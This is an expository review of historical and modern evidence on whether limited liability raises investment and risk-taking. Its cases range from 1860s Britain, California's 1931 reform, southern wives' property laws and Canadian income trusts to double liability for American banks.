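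The financial crisis of 1866 complicates this comparison. A company founded in 1859 turned four in 1863, three years before the crisis, while one founded in 1863 was three when it hit. Vuillemey measures returns against the market, which helps, but a crisis may hurt young companies more than old ones. He replies that the rush of weak companies was part of the boom that collapsed. He also acknowledges that his comparison is not a difference-in-differences study, which would compare companies affected by the law with similar unaffected ones, before and after the law changed. He therefore cannot fully rule out that the years after 1862 were worse for new companies for other reasons.

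Any rule that makes it easier to start a company is also likely to lower average quality. The companies that would have started anyway are probably the strongest, so the additional ones will tend to be weaker, even if each is worth starting. Vuillemey's results count against the idea that many excellent projects were waiting for the reform, but they don't rule out a smaller gain.

The best evidence for a large effect is an estimate by the historian B. C. Hunt, which Vuillemey himself reports. Companies set up between 1862 and 1865 had about thirty times as much paid-up capital, the money shareholders had actually handed over, as companies set up between 1856 and 1862. Some of the increase may have come from owners who turned an existing business into a limited company, and some from savers who would otherwise have bought something else. More importantly, limited liability was available in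 both periods, so Hunt's estimate, like Vuillemey's comparison of companies founded before and after 1862, is weak evidence of what would have happened if owners' liability had stayed unlimited.

### The United States: limited liability before the statutes

The United States seems to fit the standard account better, because Americans formed corporations earlier and in much larger numbers. Wright (2009), in *Rise of the Corporation Nation*, counts 319 business charters before 1801 and about 20,000 by 1860. He argues that limited liability helped attract the shareholders these companies needed.

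Nobody can compare American investment before and after limited liability, because it is unclear when shareholders first had it. Most early charters did not mention it. The historians Oscar and Mary Handlin took this silence to mean that shareholders were fully liable, and concluded that investors cared little about limited liability. Wright takes it to mean that liability was limited, since only two early charters made shareholders fully liable and lawyers of the time generally assumed that owners could lose no more than their shares. Few early corporations failed to pay their creditors, so the courts had little reason to decide the question until several went bankrupt after the War of 1812. Judges then ruled that limited liability applied unless the charter said otherwise.

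Evidence from individual cases is mixed. Before it had a charter, the Bank of New York struggled to attract some investors, who feared having to pay its debts, but it still operated without one for about seven years. The founders of the Philadelphia Linen Manufactory, a colonial company without a charter, had creditors agree by contract not to pursue the shareholders. Companies could thus get some of the benefits of limited liability by contract, though this required extra paperwork and carried some legal risk.

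Wright says that nobody can measure precisely how much the corporate form contributed to growth, though he thinks it "undeniable" that it helped. His main argument is that founders would not have bothered to incorporate unless it made large businesses cheaper to run. That is good evidence that founders gained, but a charter also let a company outlive its owners, sue in its own name and accept new shareholders without starting again, so the gain cannot be credited to limited liability alone. Early charters also did little directly for industry. Of the 319 that Wright counts, 209 were for turnpikes, bridges and canals, and only seven were for manufacturing.

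Wright uses Smart's argument about lenders to explain why the United States avoided Britain's difficulties. British companies chose whether to limit their owners' liability, so lenders could see that choice as a sign of weakness. Most American corporations had limited liability automatically, so it told lenders nothing about a particular company. If Wright is correct, limited liability could have had a larger effect in one country than in the other because companies acquired it differently.

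State laws changed unevenly. According to Econlib's *Hummel on Moss* (2013), New York's law of 1811 was the first to offer manufacturers limited liability without a special charter, but fifteen years later the state's courts interpreted it as imposing double liability, the rule Congress later adopted for national banks. Massachusetts limited the liability of manufacturers' owners in 1830 because legislators feared capital would leave for other states.

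According to Weinstein, the economist Kevin Forbes found in a 1986 article that access to capital in early nineteenth-century New England improved after limited liability arrived. This is the most direct American evidence for the standard account. But the fears in Massachusetts suggest that a state's companies could also have found money more easily because investors moved their savings across the border. In that case, one state would gain what its neighbors lost, and total investment would not change. Better access to capital in one state is therefore weaker evidence about the country as a whole.

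### California waited until 1931

California offers a better test, because it kept unlimited liability until long after large public companies had become common. Its 1849 constitution made shareholders liable for a company's debts in proportion to their shares, and creditors could sue them without suing the company first. Before its reforms, England had a harsher rule of joint and several liability.

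California's rule was also milder than it sounds. Creditors could waive it by contract, and it lapsed three years after the company took on a debt. Weinstein found no example of a creditor trying to collect from the shareholders of a publicly traded California corporation. The state's economy thrived under this rule, and by 1930 Los Angeles was the fifth-largest city in the country. California's experience shows that a modern economy can grow without full limited liability, but it is weaker evidence about the effects of the harsher English rule.

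In 1928 California voters approved a constitutional amendment that allowed limited liability for companies with "Limited" or "Ltd." at the end of their names. From August 1929, an existing company could get it just by amending its by-laws to change its name. Voters approved a second amendment in 1930, and from August 1931 a new corporate code gave limited liability to California corporations generally, except banks.

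Weinstein first asked whether share prices rose when the reform became more likely. He compared six California oil companies and utilities listed on the New York Stock Exchange with similar companies from elsewhere. He looked for unusual gains in the dozen or so months when lawmakers introduced or passed a relevant measure, voters approved one, or one took effect. On average, the California shares did 0.2 percentage points a month better than the others in those months, a difference indistinguishable from zero. They did clearly better in January 1929, when legislators introduced three of the bills, but the gain came in the last three days of the month, well after the bills appeared.

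This test could have missed a large effect. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate may vary by chance, is about 2 percentage points a month. An average gain of 3 points a month would have raised California share prices by more than a third over the period, yet the test could not have distinguished it from chance. Weinstein acknowledges that his sample is small. He also collected prices for up to about 60 smaller California companies, which did slightly worse than the market in those months, but he considers those prices unreliable. *Share Price Changes and the Arrival of Limited Liability in California* (Weinstein 2003), the published study of share prices, also reports no evidence of a change.

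Companies' actions are more informative than their share prices. If limited liability had been worth much to owners, companies should have rushed to add the one word to their names that would secure it. Of the six listed companies, only Southern California Edison did so. The board minutes of another, Pacific Lighting, contain no mention of the subject, although the board used a different amendment from the same 1928 ballot to extend the company's legal life. Statewide, corporate name changes fell by more than 15 percent in the year after the option became available.

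Weinstein also examined whether the reform encouraged people to form companies. New incorporations in California rose by only about 2 percent in the first year. Between 1931 and 1934, the number of corporations filing federal tax returns grew in California and fell in Arizona, Nevada and Oregon, which is consistent with the reform having helped. But the Great Depression was under way, and California's companies had for years been more profitable than those in the neighboring states. He calls the evidence for any effect on company formation weak at best.

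He warns against applying this result to the present. Tort claims large enough to bankrupt a company were then practically unknown. He found no tort class action against a California corporation between 1900 and 1928, and nobody in the debate over the reform mentioned tort victims. His tests therefore concern voluntary creditors, and the results fit the prediction that these creditors adjust their prices and little else changes. The California Bankers Association took no position on the reform. The only organized group that kept opposing it was the San Francisco Association of Credit Men, which represented suppliers who sold goods on credit and could not easily negotiate a guarantee for every order.

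The California rule seemed to affect how investors and companies behaved. The economists Leonce Bargeron and Kenneth Lehn compared California companies with similar ones elsewhere in a working paper, parts of which are reprinted in Derecho Mercantil España's *La relevancia de la responsabilidad limitada* (2012). Before 1931, shares in the companies outside California changed hands more than five times as often as shares in the California companies. This seems to conflict with the argument that pro rata liability does little harm to share trading. California companies also had less risky assets. In the crash of October 1929, their shares did 12 percentage points worse than expected, against 3 points for the others, which suggests that investors worried about the risk to their personal wealth.

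Bargeron and Lehn give a reason to think the liability rule mattered, even though Weinstein could not detect an effect on share values. Supporters of limited liability count more trading and more risk-taking among its benefits. But California companies may have differed from the others in ways that the comparison missed, and riskier assets are not necessarily more innovative. Shares can also trade publicly under unlimited liability, as those of American Express did until 1965 (Weinstein 2008, *Don't Buy Shares without It*).

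### Why the dates settle so little

Limited liability was not necessary for industrial growth, since Britain industrialized before it was generally available and California prospered for decades without it. Any smaller contribution is much harder to measure, because legislators do not change the law at random moments. If Vuillemey is right that growing wealth led Parliament to liberalize company law, anyone comparing the years before and after would credit the law with growth that helped to cause its liberalization.

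Other features of the history would make the effect look too small. Companies with charters or suitable contracts had limited liability before the reforms, while many British companies kept some extra liability for their shareholders afterward. Most owners therefore experienced a much smaller change than the step from fully unlimited to fully limited liability, and a small response does not prove that the full step would have had little effect.

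Comparing companies under different rules at the same time removes the effects of booms and crises that affect all of them equally. Weinstein compared California with other states in this way, but his main test had only six companies in the California group. A more convincing test would compare many companies whose owners' liability changed at a time they did not choose with similar companies whose owners' liability stayed the same.

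## When a change in owners' liability can be isolated, does investment rise?

Companies that choose limited liability differ from companies that don't, and researchers can mistake those differences for effects of the rule. Suppose a brewery limits its owners' liability because it wants to build a second plant and needs outside shareholders to pay for it. Its investment will rise, but it was already planning to expand. This bias can also make limited liability look worse than it is, because in Nosal and Smart's model, risky companies gain the most from choosing it.

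### What a natural experiment adds

A natural experiment avoids this problem by using a change that the companies did not choose, such as a new law that covers one group but not a similar one.

Researchers usually compare the two groups using difference-in-differences. Suppose a province limits the liability of some companies' owners, and those companies' capital spending (what they pay for buildings, machines and other lasting assets) rises from 20 to 29 percent of their assets. Over the same years, capital spending rises from 18 to 24 percent of assets at similar companies the law did not affect. The increase is 9 percentage points in the first group and 6 in the second, so the estimated effect of the law is 3 points.

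The subtraction removes lasting differences between the groups, as well as shared booms and slumps. It does not remove the effects of anything else that hits only one group at about the same time as the law. The result therefore depends on what economists call the parallel trends assumption, which in the example means that the first group's spending would also have risen by 6 points without the law. Researchers can check whether the groups' spending moved together before the law, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Researchers must also ask why the legislature acted when it did, since a change in liability that companies lobbied for is close to one they chose themselves.

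### Protecting wives' property in the American South

One change in liability that is unusually easy to isolate affected married couples. In the 1840s South, borrowers who could not repay had almost no protection. Congress passed a bankruptcy law in 1841 but soon repealed it, and creditors could threaten debtors with prison. When a woman married, most of her property other than land became her husband's, so his creditors could seize it. That property often included enslaved people, whom southern law treated as assets.

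After the financial crisis of 1837 ruined many families, southern states began to shield wives' property from their husbands' creditors. Mississippi passed the first such law in 1839, and by January 1850 Alabama, Florida, Kentucky, North Carolina and Tennessee had passed similar ones. A planter whose business failed could still lose everything he owned, but the family kept what his wife had brought to the marriage. *Limited liability and investment* (Koudijs and Salisbury, 2020) uses these laws to study a partial move away from unlimited liability.

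The laws covered only new marriages, because the Constitution did not let states rewrite existing contracts. Koudijs and Salisbury could therefore compare couples in the same state who married a few months apart and so lived under different rules. States acted in different years, so the researchers could also compare couples across states and separate the effect of the law from the effect of having been married longer. A law protected more of a household's property when the wife had brought more of it, which let them compare couples by how much the law shielded.

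In the working-paper version, *Bankruptcy and Investment* (2016), Koudijs and Salisbury linked marriage records to the 1850 census, which listed each household's land and enslaved people. They counted the value of both as the household's investment. This left 19,672 couples whose families' earlier wealth they could estimate.

On average, the laws had no measurable effect on investment, but investment rose where most of the property came from the husband and fell where most came from the wife. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) in the gap between the husband's and the wife's family wealth added about 6 percent to the law's effect on investment. The figure was 12 percent under a method that allows for the 44 percent of couples with no recorded property.

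### Why the same protection could help or hurt

Protecting a wife's property insures the couple against losing everything, but it also reduces their collateral, the property a lender can seize if the loan goes bad. Suppose two couples each own $10,000 of property, and banks will lend up to half of what they could seize. Before the law, each couple could borrow $5,000 but borrows only $2,000, because a failure might leave the family with nothing. Once the law protects the wife's share, each couple would like to borrow $3,000.

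| | Husband brought $9,000, wife $1,000 | Husband brought $2,000, wife $8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Most they can borrow before the law | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| What they borrow before the law | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Most they can borrow after the law | $4,500 | $1,000 |
| What they borrow after the law | $3,000 | $1,000 |

The couple on the left invests more, because lenders will lend it almost as much as before and the family will keep some property if the investment fails. The couple on the right is just as willing to take a risk, but nobody will lend it the money. Neither spouse could pledge the wife's property to get a loan, because a married woman could not sign a contract in her own name.

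In Koudijs and Salisbury's model, some investment may have risen simply because the laws generally required couples to keep the wife's property invested, so the family could no longer sell those assets and spend the money. More importantly, they assume that households could raise money only through ordinary loans. If households could have sold outsiders a share in their farms' profits and losses, they would already have had insurance, and the law could only have reduced investment by removing collateral. Protection is therefore most likely to raise investment where people have no other way to share their risks.

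### How far to trust the southern result

The evidence that protection reduced investment is stronger than the evidence that it increased investment. Koudijs and Salisbury examined the two families' wealth separately and found that the law's effect was clearly less favorable when the wife came from a richer family, by roughly 18 to 20 percent per standard deviation. A richer husband made the effect about 6 percent more favorable, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The standard error of the average effect was about 10 percent, so even for couples with fairly rich husbands, investment may not have changed.

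The measure of family wealth is also rough. The 1840 census did not record what a bride or groom owned, so the researchers used the average number of enslaved people held by households with the same surname in that person's birth state. They could link only about a fifth of the marriage records to the 1850 census, and their method favored people with unusual names. Three of the six states passed their main laws in 1848 or later, so protected couples there had at most a little over two years to change how much they invested.

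Koudijs and Salisbury could not observe loans either, but they have one indirect sign that credit tightened. Lenders preferred enslaved people to land as security, because an owner could move them and put them to different work. After the laws, couples with poorer husbands held a larger share of their property in enslaved people, as borrowers short of collateral might. Couples with richer wives did not, although the same reasoning applies to them.

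The laws also made rich women more likely to marry poorer men. If couples with relatively rich husbands became better matched in other ways, that could explain their greater wealth in 1850. But these couples were slightly less likely to have children, and the researchers found no sign that they stayed together more often. Parents seem to have left more to their daughters once the law protected the inheritance, which should have weakened the result by raising the property of couples with richer wives.

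Because the laws covered only newlyweds, they probably had little effect on interest rates for everyone else. That makes the comparison cleaner, but a law protecting all borrowers could have changed how much lenders were willing to lend in total. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) found no evidence in *For Richer, for Poorer* that similar protection for New England bankers raised firms' investment in the bankers' counties.

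### Canada's income trusts

Canada's income trusts are a modern case involving large businesses. An income trust was a fund, listed on the stock exchange, that owned an operating company and passed nearly all of its cash to investors, known as unitholders. This avoided most corporate tax, and by the end of 2006 there were 216 trusts worth about C$155 billion. But a trust is not a corporation, and until 2004 only Quebec limited unitholders' losses by law to what they had invested.

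Many lawyers thought the danger was remote. Nobody had recorded a major lawsuit against a listed trust, and most accident victims would have had a claim against the operating company first. Pension funds still avoided the trusts. Alberta then limited unitholders' liability from July 2004 and Ontario from January 2005. Manitoba, British Columbia and Saskatchewan followed by May 2006.

Koskinen, Nguyen and Pandes (2021), in *Does Limited Liability Matter?*, compared 70 trusts with about 250 listed corporations in the same industries from 2001 to 2006. The corporations' shareholders already had limited liability, so the laws did not affect them. They also used trusts in provinces that had not yet passed the laws as comparisons. The table shows the estimated changes after the laws, in percentage points of the previous year's assets.

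| Outcome | Energy trusts | Other trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Net money raised from outside | +18.1 | +2.4 (could be chance) |
| Net borrowing | +5.3 | +5.9 |
| Capital spending | +5.1 | +0.7 (could be chance) |
| Cash spent on buying other businesses | +5.9 | +0.5 (could be chance) |

The 18.1 figure means that an energy trust raised additional money equal to 18.1 percent of its assets, or about C$144 million a year for the average trust, not that it raised 18.1 percent more than before. The estimate falls to a little over 8 percent of assets when Koskinen and colleagues compare each trust with the single most similar corporation.

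Energy trusts had been spending about 29 percent of their assets on capital projects each year, so the rise of 5.1 percentage points is an increase of about 17 percent. The evidence for this rise is weaker than for the rise in financing, because it is statistically significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds. Energy trusts also spent at least as much of the new money on buying other businesses as on new equipment. Such purchases enlarge the trust but mostly transfer existing oil fields and companies to a new owner. Profits and payouts to unitholders rose as well, which suggests the trusts did not simply waste the money.

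Other trusts, including restaurants, cinemas and food companies, had less need for expensive equipment. They borrowed more and spent more on selling and administration, but their profits did not rise. The researchers treat spending on selling and administration as a rough sign of investment in things like brands.

Investors seem to have valued the change. Over the three days around the first news of Alberta's law, Alberta trusts gained 1.1 percent relative to the market. Ontario trusts gained 2.2 percent over the three days around the passage of Ontario's law. Weinstein found no such gain in his tests of California's 1928–31 reforms. But Alberta trusts also gained 2.1 percent around the passage of Ontario's law, although their unitholders were already protected. Koskinen and colleagues suggest that large investors were waiting until the whole class of trusts looked safe. Other good news about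 trusts on those days would produce the same pattern.

### Did the trusts' lenders lose out?

The Canadian researchers looked for risk shifting, in which owners take gambles whose losses fall partly on others. Owners gambling at their lenders' expense would tend to take cash out of the business, but energy trusts' cash holdings rose after the laws. Trusts with more debt showed no sign of risk shifting either. The trusts' unit prices became more volatile, so they did take more risk, but their debts averaged only 19 percent of assets, which left lenders plenty to claim if a venture failed.

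Lenders may also have adjusted their terms to protect themselves, as the theory predicts. After the laws, trusts of both kinds issued more convertible debt, which a lender can exchange for units if the business does well. A lender who shares in the gains has less to fear from a borrower who takes big risks. The researchers did not measure interest rates, however.

Koskinen and colleagues' test covers only lenders. They think energy trusts responded more strongly partly because the trusts needed more capital and partly because they faced larger liabilities, such as those for environmental accidents. Trusts with larger liabilities would also be expected to respond more strongly if some of the gain came from shifting accident losses to victims. The study did not measure spills, safety spending or unpaid claims. Any such shift of losses was probably small, because the operating companies' victims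 could seldom have collected from unitholders even before the laws.

### Why trusts and corporations might have diverged anyway

Of the 25 energy trusts on the researchers' list, 24 were in Alberta, so nearly all gained protection on the same day. The energy results therefore come mainly from comparing Alberta's energy trusts with energy corporations. Anything else that favored trusts over corporations from mid-2004 would look like an effect of the law.

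Several other factors could explain the result. Oil prices were rising, although they were rising for the corporations in the comparison too. Income trusts were popular because interest rates were low and their tax treatment was generous, until the federal government announced on October 31, 2006 that it would end the tax advantage. The main Canadian stock index began to include trusts in December 2005, which could have attracted new buyers, but the results changed little when Koskinen and colleagues accounted for this. They also found that trusts and corporations had not begun to diverge in the year before the laws, though one year is a short time in which to detect a difference in trends.

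They tested whether economic growth, unemployment or the growing number of trusts predicted when a province would pass a law, and none did. But only a handful of provinces passed one, so the test could easily have missed a real connection.

Even if the law caused the whole increase, total investment in Canada may not have risen by that much. Investors who bought trust units may have sold shares in corporations to pay for them. The corporations would then have raised less money because of the law, which would lower the benchmark and exaggerate the effect on trusts.

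Koskinen and colleagues argue that their estimates are a lower bound on the importance of limited liability, because the risk before the laws was so remote. But the large response to a small legal change may also have had causes unrelated to what unitholders could actually lose. Some institutions may have had policies against buying anything without a formal guarantee, in which case the laws would have brought in their money whatever the true risk. Institutional investors did raise their share of energy trusts from about 12 percent to 18 percent. If such policies explain part of the response, the Canadian result is a poor guide to what would happen if owners were freed from a liability that creditors regularly enforced.

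### When Wall Street gave up partnership

Limiting financiers' liability can also change which companies they finance. When a company sells new shares, an investment bank usually buys them at a fixed price and resells them to investors. The bank loses money if it overestimates demand, and investors may sue it if the price later collapses. For much of the twentieth century, American investment banks were partnerships whose managing partners were personally liable for such losses. From the 1970s, the banks converted to corporations and other forms with limited liability.

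In *Limited Liability in Investment Banking and Firms' Access to Capital*, Diao, Golubov and Pandes (2026) studied six banks that converted to limited liability, including Goldman Sachs, Salomon Brothers and Bear Stearns. They compared the companies each bank served in the four years before and the four years after its conversion with the clients of similarly ranked banks that kept their legal form.

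The converted banks took on riskier clients. Among the companies they brought to the stock market, the share less than eight years old rose by 13 percentage points relative to the other banks, and the share in technology rose by 11 points. Before-and-after comparisons of companies selling additional shares show a similar move toward less profitable and more volatile businesses. The average credit rating of companies issuing bonds fell by about one notch.

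Young companies gained access to these banks, but their shares rose by an extra 9.5 percentage points on the first day of trading, which means the companies had sold them more cheaply than they might have. The researchers found no sign that the banks had become careless about checking clients. The time between announcing a share sale and completing it did not shorten, and the new clients were no more likely to perform badly over the next five years.

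Existing clients' share prices fell by 0.4 percent on average when their bank announced its conversion, and smaller clients' fell by about 0.8 percent. Smaller clients and those that had sold shares through the bank later cut their capital spending by 12 to 14 percent relative to the clients of other banks. Large clients and those that had only issued bonds did not. A bank with limited staff may have given its old clients less attention once it could take on riskier, more lucrative ones.

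The six banks chose when to convert, so this is not a natural experiment, and Diao and colleagues describe their results as associations for that reason. A bank that expected to work with riskier companies might have converted first to protect its partners. The researchers reply that banks converted mainly because their trading businesses needed more capital, which had little to do with their business of selling companies' new shares. That reduces the concern, but a bank with more capital can also take more risk, whatever its partners' personal liability. Four of the six converted by selling shares to the public or merging into a public company, so they may have gained capital and limited liability together. However, Diao and colleagues did not find the same changes at banks that went public when their owners already had limited liability, which makes new capital a less likely explanation.

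Much of the evidence comes from Goldman Sachs. It converted after heavy trading losses in 1994, so the years that followed included the technology boom. The comparison with other banks removes the boom's effect only if the boom affected all the banks equally. When the researchers left Goldman out, some results were no longer statistically clear, though the increase in technology companies remained.

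### What the extra money bought

Limits on owners' liability raised investment mainly where fear of personal loss had kept money out and lenders still had enough to claim. Energy trusts had little debt, expensive projects and a group of investors who had refused to buy. Southern couples with most of their property protected became willing to borrow but could not, because their lenders had too little to seize.

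Accident victims cannot hold back as those lenders did, so a cap on what a company owes its victims could raise investment more reliably than the southern laws did. But for the same reason, any increase would be weaker evidence that the projects were worth their full cost.

More investment also doesn't necessarily mean more innovation. In the South, households bought land and enslaved people, which expanded their businesses without creating anything new, and the owners' gains came from forced labor. In Canada, the money went to oil and gas projects, acquisitions of other businesses and higher selling costs. None of the three studies measured patents, research spending or new products.

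The Wall Street evidence is the most closely related to innovation, because young technology companies often develop new products. But Diao and colleagues measured which banks served these companies, so their results don't show whether more technology companies got funding overall. A company that Goldman Sachs brought to the stock market might otherwise have used another bank or raised the money privately.

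Research on personal bankruptcy gives a reason to doubt that limiting liability automatically increases innovation. Koudijs and Salisbury cite work by Geraldo Cerqueiro and colleagues, who found less innovative activity where American states let debtors keep more of their property from creditors. Inventors often need outside money before they have anything to sell, and lenders offer less when they can recover less.

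## Did banks take more risk when their owners had less to lose?

Research on southern planters and income trusts mostly measured how much people invested. Researchers can more easily study in banks whether protected owners also gamble with other people's money. Banks fail often enough for researchers to count the failures, and until the 1930s liability rules for bank owners differed between American states. Banks also run mostly on borrowed money, so their owners have more to gain from a gamble whose losses fall partly on others. The state-chartered banks in *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter et al., 2021) had debts averaging 82 percent of their assets at the end of 1928.

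### How double liability worked

Under double liability, the owners of a failed bank lost their shares and could also be charged up to the shares' face value. Suppose a bank has $1 million in assets, funded by $900,000 of deposits and $100,000 from shareholders. Its managers can take a gamble with an even chance of gaining $180,000 or losing $250,000, which is an average loss of $35,000. The table shows who would gain or lose, in thousands of dollars.

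| Rule | Owners if it succeeds | Owners if it fails | Owners on average | Depositors if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited liability | +180 | −100 | +40 | −150 |
| Double liability, half the charge collected | +180 | −150 | +15 | −100 |
| Double liability, all of it collected | +180 | −200 | −10 | −50 |

Owners with limited liability want the gamble because depositors bear most of the loss, but owners who would have to pay the whole extra charge don't. If those owners expect to escape half of it, the gamble looks attractive again, so the effect of double liability depended on how well officials collected the charge.

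When a bank failed, an official called a receiver sold its assets and billed the shareholders if the proceeds fell short. Mitchener and Richardson (2013), in *Does "Skin in the Game" Reduce Risk Taking*, report that federal officials recovered $68.4 million this way between 1865 and 1934, about half of what receivers demanded and 28.3 percent of what creditors of failed national banks lost. Owners could not easily avoid paying by selling their shares, because anyone who sold after a bank got into trouble remained liable. In some states, sellers could be billed for up to a year after any sale if the buyer was insolvent.

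The people who approved a bank's loans were among those who would have to pay if it failed. Federal law required every director of a national bank to own at least $1,000 of its stock, and the bank's top officers sat on the board. In Iowa, each director of a state bank with more than $50,000 in capital had to own 5 percent of the shares. A wealthy director who expected the receiver to find him faced the situation in the table's last row, even if many other shareholders paid nothing.

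About half the states had adopted double liability by the early 1850s (Bodenhorn 2015, *Double Liability at Early American Banks*). Six adopted it alongside "free banking" laws, which required banks to back their paper money with bonds. The bonds protected banknote holders, and double liability protected other creditors, such as depositors. Double liability may later have also served as a cheap substitute for inspectors. Of the 39 states that eventually adopted it, 32 did so before they had a banking department.

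By 1929, 38 states imposed double liability or something stricter on the banks they chartered. Federally chartered national banks were under double liability everywhere. Shares remained easy to trade. Bodenhorn found no drop in trading after states adopted double liability before the Civil War, although ownership became more concentrated.

### Why Congress dropped it

The Great Depression made double liability hard to collect and unpopular. Receivers demanded money from shareholders who were in financial trouble. Many of them had bought bank stock during the boom of the 1920s or inherited it, and had no influence over the loans that had gone bad. The risk of having to pay also discouraged investors from buying shares in weak banks just when policymakers wanted banks to raise new money.

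In 1933 Congress created federal deposit insurance and exempted newly issued national bank shares from double liability. From July 1937, national banks could also end double liability on their older shares by giving six months' notice, and most did so immediately. By 1953 all but 25 of almost 5,000 national banks had opted out, and Congress ended double liability for the rest.

Lawmakers replaced double liability with other protections for depositors. At least 15 states lifted it only for banks that joined the federal insurance scheme, and at least 12 lifted it only for banks that had kept enough of their profits as a cushion. The repeal is therefore weak evidence that double liability had failed to restrain bankers. The law professors Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller have argued that the country was wrong to exchange double liability for deposit insurance.

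### Comparing states with different rules

Esty (1998), in *The impact of contingent liability on commercial bank risk taking*, compared 84 publicly traded banks from 1900 to 1915 in California, where owners had unlimited liability, Illinois, which had double liability, and Missouri, which had limited liability. Banks under stricter liability rules had steadier share prices and held fewer risky assets. They were also less likely to add risky assets when their net worth fell, which is when owners with limited liability have the strongest reason to gamble.

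With only three states, any other difference between their economies or regulators could have produced the same pattern. Mitchener and Richardson also report Esty's finding that fewer new banks opened where owners' liability was stricter. This may be a drawback, since some of the banks that never opened may have been worth opening.

Grossman (2001), in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking*, compared states from 1892 to 1930 and concluded that double liability reduced risk-taking but did not guarantee stability when financial distress was widespread. Banks in states with limited liability failed more often in normal times but less often in crises, especially in 1930. In the Panic of 1837, by contrast, banks with limited liability were more likely to fail, and a comparison of counties from 1929 to 1933 found no clear connection between liability and bank closures. Like Esty's work, *Contingent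 Capital and Bank Risk-Taking among British Banks before World War I* associates larger extra liability with less risk.

Mitchener and Richardson compared state-chartered banks with national banks in the same state from 1910 to 1955. A local slump would hurt both kinds of bank, but state liability laws applied only to the state-chartered ones. Leverage, the dollars of assets a bank holds for each dollar of its owners' money, averaged about 7 in the 1920s. Leverage was about 0.5 lower under double liability, which means about $25,000 less in assets for a bank with $50,000 of owners' money.

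In the 1920s, owners' money equaled about 20.8 percent of loans at a typical bank with double liability and 19.2 percent at one with limited liability. Banks with limited liability thus lent about 8 percent more per dollar of owners' money, and a smaller share of bad loans could bankrupt them. Both sides of the debate over capping liability can cite this result, because limited liability came with more lending but less protection against losses.

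Much of the change in liability laws came in the mid-1930s, along with deposit insurance and new rules on retained profits. Mitchener and Richardson tried to separate these effects for the years after 1933. They estimate that requiring banks to join the insurance scheme raised leverage by about 0.5, and that requiring them to retain more profits lowered it by about the same amount. They used state totals, so they could not tell whether particular banks became riskier.

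Bodenhorn, by contrast, found that after New York and Rhode Island imposed double liability, leverage at their banks rose by about 25 percentage points relative to banks whose liability rule had not changed. He argues that creditors were willing to lend more for each dollar of capital because they could also collect from the owners. If a bank has $100,000 of capital and its owners might have to pay another $100,000, its depositors are safer than its accounts show.

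Leverage is a poor measure of risk when liability rules differ. Owners with more liability might borrow less because they would lose more if the bank failed, or borrow more because lenders feel safer. Bad loans and bank failures are better measures.

### Bankers who married after the law changed

Koudijs and colleagues examined the loans directly in their study of New England banks from 1867 to 1880. New England states also protected wives' property from their husbands' creditors, and, as in the South, the laws covered only new marriages. Two bankers in similar jobs could therefore have very different amounts to lose if their banks failed.

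Banks whose managers had married after a law passed had higher leverage, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and took longer to admit losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. Depositors and shareholders judge a bank partly by its accounts, so a manager who keeps a bad loan on the books at full value can keep lending their money.

Bankers who had married recently were presumably younger on average, and inexperience can also lead to bad loans. But inexperience alone would not explain why the effects were largest where the law had reduced a banker's liability most. This makes the study stronger than a comparison of whole states, where all banks under one rule also share the same economy and regulators.

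If liability had been making bankers too cautious, relaxing it should also have helped local firms get loans for worthwhile projects, but the researchers found no evidence that those firms invested more. Some of the new loans may have gone to borrowers who would otherwise have used another bank, and fraudulent loans would not have funded any real investment.

County totals could easily hide a modest benefit, especially if only some of a county's bankers had married after the law or if its banks lent to firms elsewhere. Still, the researchers found the harm and no sign of the benefit, and this is the most useful single result on the two claims about limited liability because they looked for both effects of the same legal change.

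When southern laws protected a large share of a couple's property, lenders held back and investment fell. The New England banks, by contrast, had higher leverage, which suggests that depositors did not hold back enough to offset the bankers' willingness to take risks. A planter's creditors could see what he owned, but few depositors would have known when their bank's cashier had married.

### Neighboring states in the Great Depression

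The largest test comes from Aldunate and colleagues, including Peter Koudijs, who also worked on the New England study. They followed about 4,200 state-chartered banks from the end of 1928 to February 1933, just before the national bank holiday that March, when the government closed every bank and decided which could reopen.

The researchers matched banks in six states with limited liability to banks in neighboring states with double liability. For example, they paired Connecticut with Massachusetts and Alabama with Georgia. Both states in a pair had to belong to the same Federal Reserve district, because the regional Federal Reserve banks responded to the crisis in different ways. The states also had to have similar failure rates among national banks, which suggests that the Depression hit them about equally hard. The researchers kept only banks of similar size, since small rural banks failed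 most often.

A bank counted as distressed if it closed permanently or temporarily, was taken over by another bank, or had to raise new capital after losses. Banks with limited liability were 8.4 percentage points, or 29 percent, more likely to become distressed than banks with double liability. That implies distress rates of about 37 percent with limited liability and 29 percent with double liability. Banks with limited liability were 20 percent more likely to close permanently and 69 percent more likely to be taken over. Limited liability was associated with more distress in all eight pairs of areas, from New England to the South.

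Counting takeovers as distress matters because the gap was widest among them. The researchers justify this choice by showing that banks wrote down their paid-in capital in 84 percent of takeovers, which suggests that most of the purchased banks were in trouble.

Aldunate and colleagues then used national banks to remove any remaining differences between the states. The estimated effect of limited liability grew but became less certain. If liability made no difference, luck would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The researchers had already chosen states where national banks did about equally well, so including national banks mainly added noise. The second estimate depends less on that matching than the first does, and more on national banks being a good benchmark.

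They also found that neither differences in state regulation nor differences in the kinds of owners who chose state charters could explain the gap. All the states in the double liability group had adopted their rule by 1893, so no legislature had picked it in response to the boom of the 1920s. But this also means nobody could compare the same banks before and after a change in the rule.

Under double liability, owners paid only after a bank had failed, so the rule did not keep banks open by giving them more money. If it caused the gap, it must have changed what owners, managers or depositors did beforehand. Yet in 1928 the two groups of banks had similar leverage and cash reserves. Aldunate and colleagues suggest that banks with limited liability had made riskier loans, a difference their published accounts did not show, or gambled more after their first losses. The researchers did not observe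 either directly, and the banks' accounts often lumped loans and securities together.

### Did double liability make depositors less watchful?

Anderson, Barth and Choi (2018), in *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline*, an FDIC working paper, argue that double liability had two opposite effects on risk. It gave owners more to lose, and so more reason to be careful. But it also made depositors more confident of getting their money back, so they were less likely to withdraw it when they heard bad news, and the threat of withdrawals helps keep a bank careful. In their model the net effect on risk could go either way.

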